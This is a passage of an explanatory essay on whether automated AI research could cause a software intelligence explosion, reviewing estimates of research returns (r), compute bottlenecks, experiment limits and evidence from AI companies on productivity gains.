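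Another reply is that developers already use all the hardware they can buy. When Yudkowsky wrote in 2008, most of the world's computers weren't used for AI, and a new algorithm could have run on them. Today companies compete for AI chips and keep them in use, so an AI can't get a thousand times more hardware just by using idle chips.

However, busy chips can still be used inefficiently. An algorithm that got ten times as much out of each chip would have the same effect as multiplying every AI data centre by ten, and the data centres' owners could install it as soon as they had trained a model with it. Recent investment has therefore reduced the idle part of the overhang while increasing the amount of hardware that a better algorithm could use. It has also made an amateur who found such an algorithm less likely to keep an advantage for long, because companies with large clusters could run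 it on far more chips once they knew about it.

### The software intelligence explosion

In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI improves algorithms, while the amount of hardware stays about the same. This does not depend on any one breakthrough, unlike the jolt that Yudkowsky and Byrnes describe, which requires a new idea. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) examine what would happen if AI could do all the work of AI researchers.

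Takeoff would begin with a large increase in the number of researchers, because training a model takes far more computing than running a copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimate that the computing power used to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, and within a few years many millions. They allow that the earliest automated researchers might be very inefficient. If each needed thousands of seconds of thinking to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies would equal only a few thousand experts. Each copy would do more as the software became more efficient. They guess that the time AI software takes to double in efficiency would fall from about six months to one or two.

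What happens next depends on whether the number of AIs doing research grows fast enough to keep up as the research gets harder. In the simplest example, one AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers double AI's efficiency. The same chips can then run two AIs, which write two papers a month.

- If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down.
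- If each takes 1.5 times as many (2, 3, 4.5), they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Progress speeds up, and on paper efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

Eth and Davidson describe this with a number, r, which is how many times software output doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Output means the total amount of thinking AI can do on the same chips, counting a smarter AI as equivalent to more copies. Each doubling of output takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much effort as the last, but AI can do twice as much thinking in the same time, so the doubling takes 2<sup>1/r − 1</sup> times as long. If r is 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes the same time. In the example, r is about 0.6 when progress slows and 1.7 when it speeds up. An r above 1 means the same as an exponent a above 1 in the earlier equation for self-improvement.

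The next table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 3 doublings in the first year (8-fold) |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 5 doublings (about 30-fold) |
| 1 | The same | 12 doublings (about 4,000-fold) |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | No finite limit after 5.6 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | No finite limit after 3.4 months |
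| 3 | 37% shorter | No finite limit after 2.7 months |

The progress in the last three rows can't continue forever, because there is presumably a best possible program for any given set of chips, and r must fall to zero as AI approaches it. Eth and Davidson, like Yudkowsky, see no reason why that limit should be just above the human level. Even in the second row, where r is 0.7, AI would improve about 30-fold in the first year, which Eth and Davidson compare to the current yearly gain from better software and more hardware combined. AI progress would therefore continue even if hardware stopped growing at that point.

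### What is r?

Since r relates progress to effort, researchers can estimate it from the work of human researchers, before AI takes over. They need to know how fast some kind of software improved and how fast the research effort behind it grew. Eth and Davidson give these figures, mostly from earlier work by Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
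| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency of AI that learns by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles with yes-or-no variables | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

They give most weight to image recognition, where the likely range is 0.8 to 2.4. The last figure is very rough. It comes from dividing the 28% yearly improvement in the typical algorithm by the 7% yearly growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees.

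Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these estimates omit. Gains from better training multiply with gains from better ways of using a trained model, and the estimates measure efficiency but largely leave out new abilities. Accounting for each of these could double r, so they raise their best guess to between 1 and 4. But all the historical progress happened while researchers were getting more computing power every year, so they lower the guess to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware. Across this range, each doubling could take anywhere from twice as long as the last to 29% less time. They conclude that a software intelligence explosion is at least fairly likely if nobody prevents it, but that we can't be confident either way.

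These adjustments are judgements, and each is as large as the gap between the estimates and the threshold of 1. A later model by Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, also includes the size of the initial speed-up, the distance to the limits of software and the losses when many researchers work in parallel. A commenter on their paper complains that half the inputs for the initial speed-up are guesses by five employees of AI companies, and worries that readers will mistake the model's formality for evidence.

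Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, argue that better statistics may not help much because research effort is hard to measure. Measuring it by counting papers about language models gives a central estimate of r above 1. But language models also benefited from ideas in other fields, such as a way of connecting layers that came from image recognition, and no one knows how much of that work to include.

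As an alternative, they use OpenAI's staff and computing from 2022 to 2025. Its computing grew at a continuous rate of 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85, while software efficiency improved at 1.1. If computing counts for two-thirds of the research effort, r is 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85), or about 0.96. This is so close to the threshold that a small error in any input could move it to the other side.

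The formula also has problems when applied to a sudden, large increase in AI researchers. It comes from studies of whole economies, where research effort grows by a few per cent a year. It implies that unlimited researchers would make unlimited progress in five minutes, even though some discoveries have to wait for the results of others. It also treats greater intelligence as equivalent to more copies, but Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world.

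*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) addresses that last problem by separating two effects of better software. Greater efficiency lets a company get more AI research out of each chip, while greater capability reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. The tasks in the paper's model depend on one another, so extra copies of an AI help less and less as long as people still have to do some of the work. A company could have millions of AI programmers and still have to wait for a few people to decide what to build. The model doesn't include the computing needed for experiments or training, which is the subject of the strongest objections.

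### Do researchers run out of experiments?

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. If AI multiplied the number of researchers by a thousand and the number of chips stayed the same, each researcher would have a thousandth as much computing power for experiments. They might think harder and choose better experiments, or they might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

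Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, more thinking can make up for a fixed amount of computing, and research can keep growing. If it is below 1, the fixed computing limits research effort, however many researchers there are. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that an explosion is plausible if the elasticity is above 1. Below 1, ideas would have to become easier to find so quickly that human researchers could cause an explosion on their own. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

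Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to salaries. If companies respond to such a change by using a lot more computing per employee, computing is probably a good substitute for people. Whitfill and Wu found an elasticity of 2.58, meaning that when salaries rose by 1% relative to the price of computing, companies used about 2.6% more computing per employee.

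They then changed one assumption and counted how many experiments nearly as large as the leading models a company can afford, since researchers may need experiments of that size. The leading models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to salaries, even though each arithmetic operation became cheaper. The same data now gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

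One version suggests that an explosion is possible, and the other that a shortage of computing would prevent it. The data can't settle which is right, because they include only 27 yearly observations and some are little more than guesses. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing at most companies, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used about nine times as much computing for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. The size of the ratio wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did. The estimate of −0.10 is especially vulnerable, since assuming a constant ratio means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. The estimate of 2.58 is also uncertain, because it fell to 0.89, below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices in another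 way.

Ho and Whitfill also consider a less extreme assumption, an elasticity of exactly 1 with computing responsible for two-thirds of research output. Fixed computing then never stops progress completely, but it divides r by three, which puts all their estimates of r below 1, the threshold for an explosion.

Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around the shortage. Automated researchers could check each experiment for mistakes, stop it as soon as the answer was clear and compare the results with everything already known. They could work on improvements that need little training, such as better instructions and tools for existing models. More efficient algorithms would also let them run more experiments of a given size on the same chips, but that helps only if small experiments remain informative. If experiments have to keep pace with the leading models, which the same algorithms also improve,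 the number of useful experiments stays the same.

OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power, which is some evidence that small experiments can be informative. But predicting how a familiar design will perform is easier than discovering a new one. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable designs of the past had much larger advantages at large scale than at small scale.

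Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use an extreme example in which better algorithms eventually stop helping without more hardware. Suppose an AI's ability is its training compute, T, multiplied by the quality of its algorithm, A, but raising A above T has no effect. With T fixed at 10, improving A from 1 to 10 raises ability from 10 to 100. Improving A from 10 to 1,000 does nothing until there are more chips. They add that developers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they expected to have more chips every year. If hardware were fixed, developers might look for different algorithms.

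Training time also limits how fast the loop can run, since a leading model often takes several months to train. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, a company could train in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain to use for a better model. They therefore expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. This seems right if efficiency keeps rising that fast, but whether it will is the point in dispute.

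### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

AI companies already use AI for much of their programming, so the loop has begun in a limited form. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether it is strong enough for progress to accelerate without any more human researchers or computing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. Their test uses the Epoch Capabilities Index and has three steps:

1. Twice as much research effort doubles algorithmic efficiency. They infer this from estimates that both have been growing about threefold a year.
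2. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, judging by how much extra training compute has added.
3. For progress to accelerate, those 4.5 points must more than double research effort in turn. Each point therefore has to add about 15%.

The best available evidence suggests a smaller effect. In a survey for Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, the company's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, 4.5 points would raise research effort by about half, less than the doubling needed. The calculation is rough because the survey and the 16 points concern different models.

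Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough but seem to be getting stronger. That conclusion is fragile even on their own inputs. If algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, and research effort only triples, each doubling of effort produces about 2.1 doublings of efficiency. The threshold then falls to about 7% per point, so 9% would be enough.

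But 9% is probably too high. People overestimate how much AI helps them, and a trial in early 2025 found that it made experienced programmers slower. Engineers who work faster also don't get proportionately more chips for their experiments. If salaries are about a third of research costs, as one estimate suggests, and computing stays fixed, working four times as fast raises total research effort by only about 60%. That is about 3% per point, well short of either threshold. So "not yet" is the more reasonable reading, although an average since early 2025 could hide a much stronger effect from the newest models.

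Most of the other evidence comes from the companies that sell the systems:

| What was measured | Result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Code that each Anthropic engineer adds per day | About 8 times as much in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
| Choices about what to do next in AI research | Claude Mythos Preview did better than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models of 2025 | Anthropic |
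| Share of OpenAI's research computing that goes to AI programmers | Grew 100-fold in six months | OpenAI |
| Technical workers' estimates of their own productivity gain | 1.4 to 2 times | METR, from a survey |

None of these results measures faster AI progress. Engineers can add eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries, and OpenAI's figure measures its spending on AI programmers, not what it gets from them. The comparison of research choices comes closer, but Anthropic designed it and tested its own model.

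Even a real acceleration might be brief. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve some parts of its own development much more than others, which could produce temporary "growth spurts". Suppose that training a model involves two processes that cost the same. If AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by almost half and then stays there until AI can improve the other. Some parts also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its use of the chip. AI might also get much better at tasks whose answers a computer can check, including much of AI research, while improving slowly at most other work. Research could then accelerate for some time with little effect on the economy.

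Hardware won't stay fixed. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, or doubling every seven months, and better AI brings in money to buy more chips. This growth matters more for an explosion that takes several years than for one that takes a few months. In the slower case, software and hardware progress would reinforce each other, and acceleration could continue even with r somewhat below 1.

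Companies could reduce much of this uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues would like them to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, then compare the results. Since that would be expensive, they also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing, or both.
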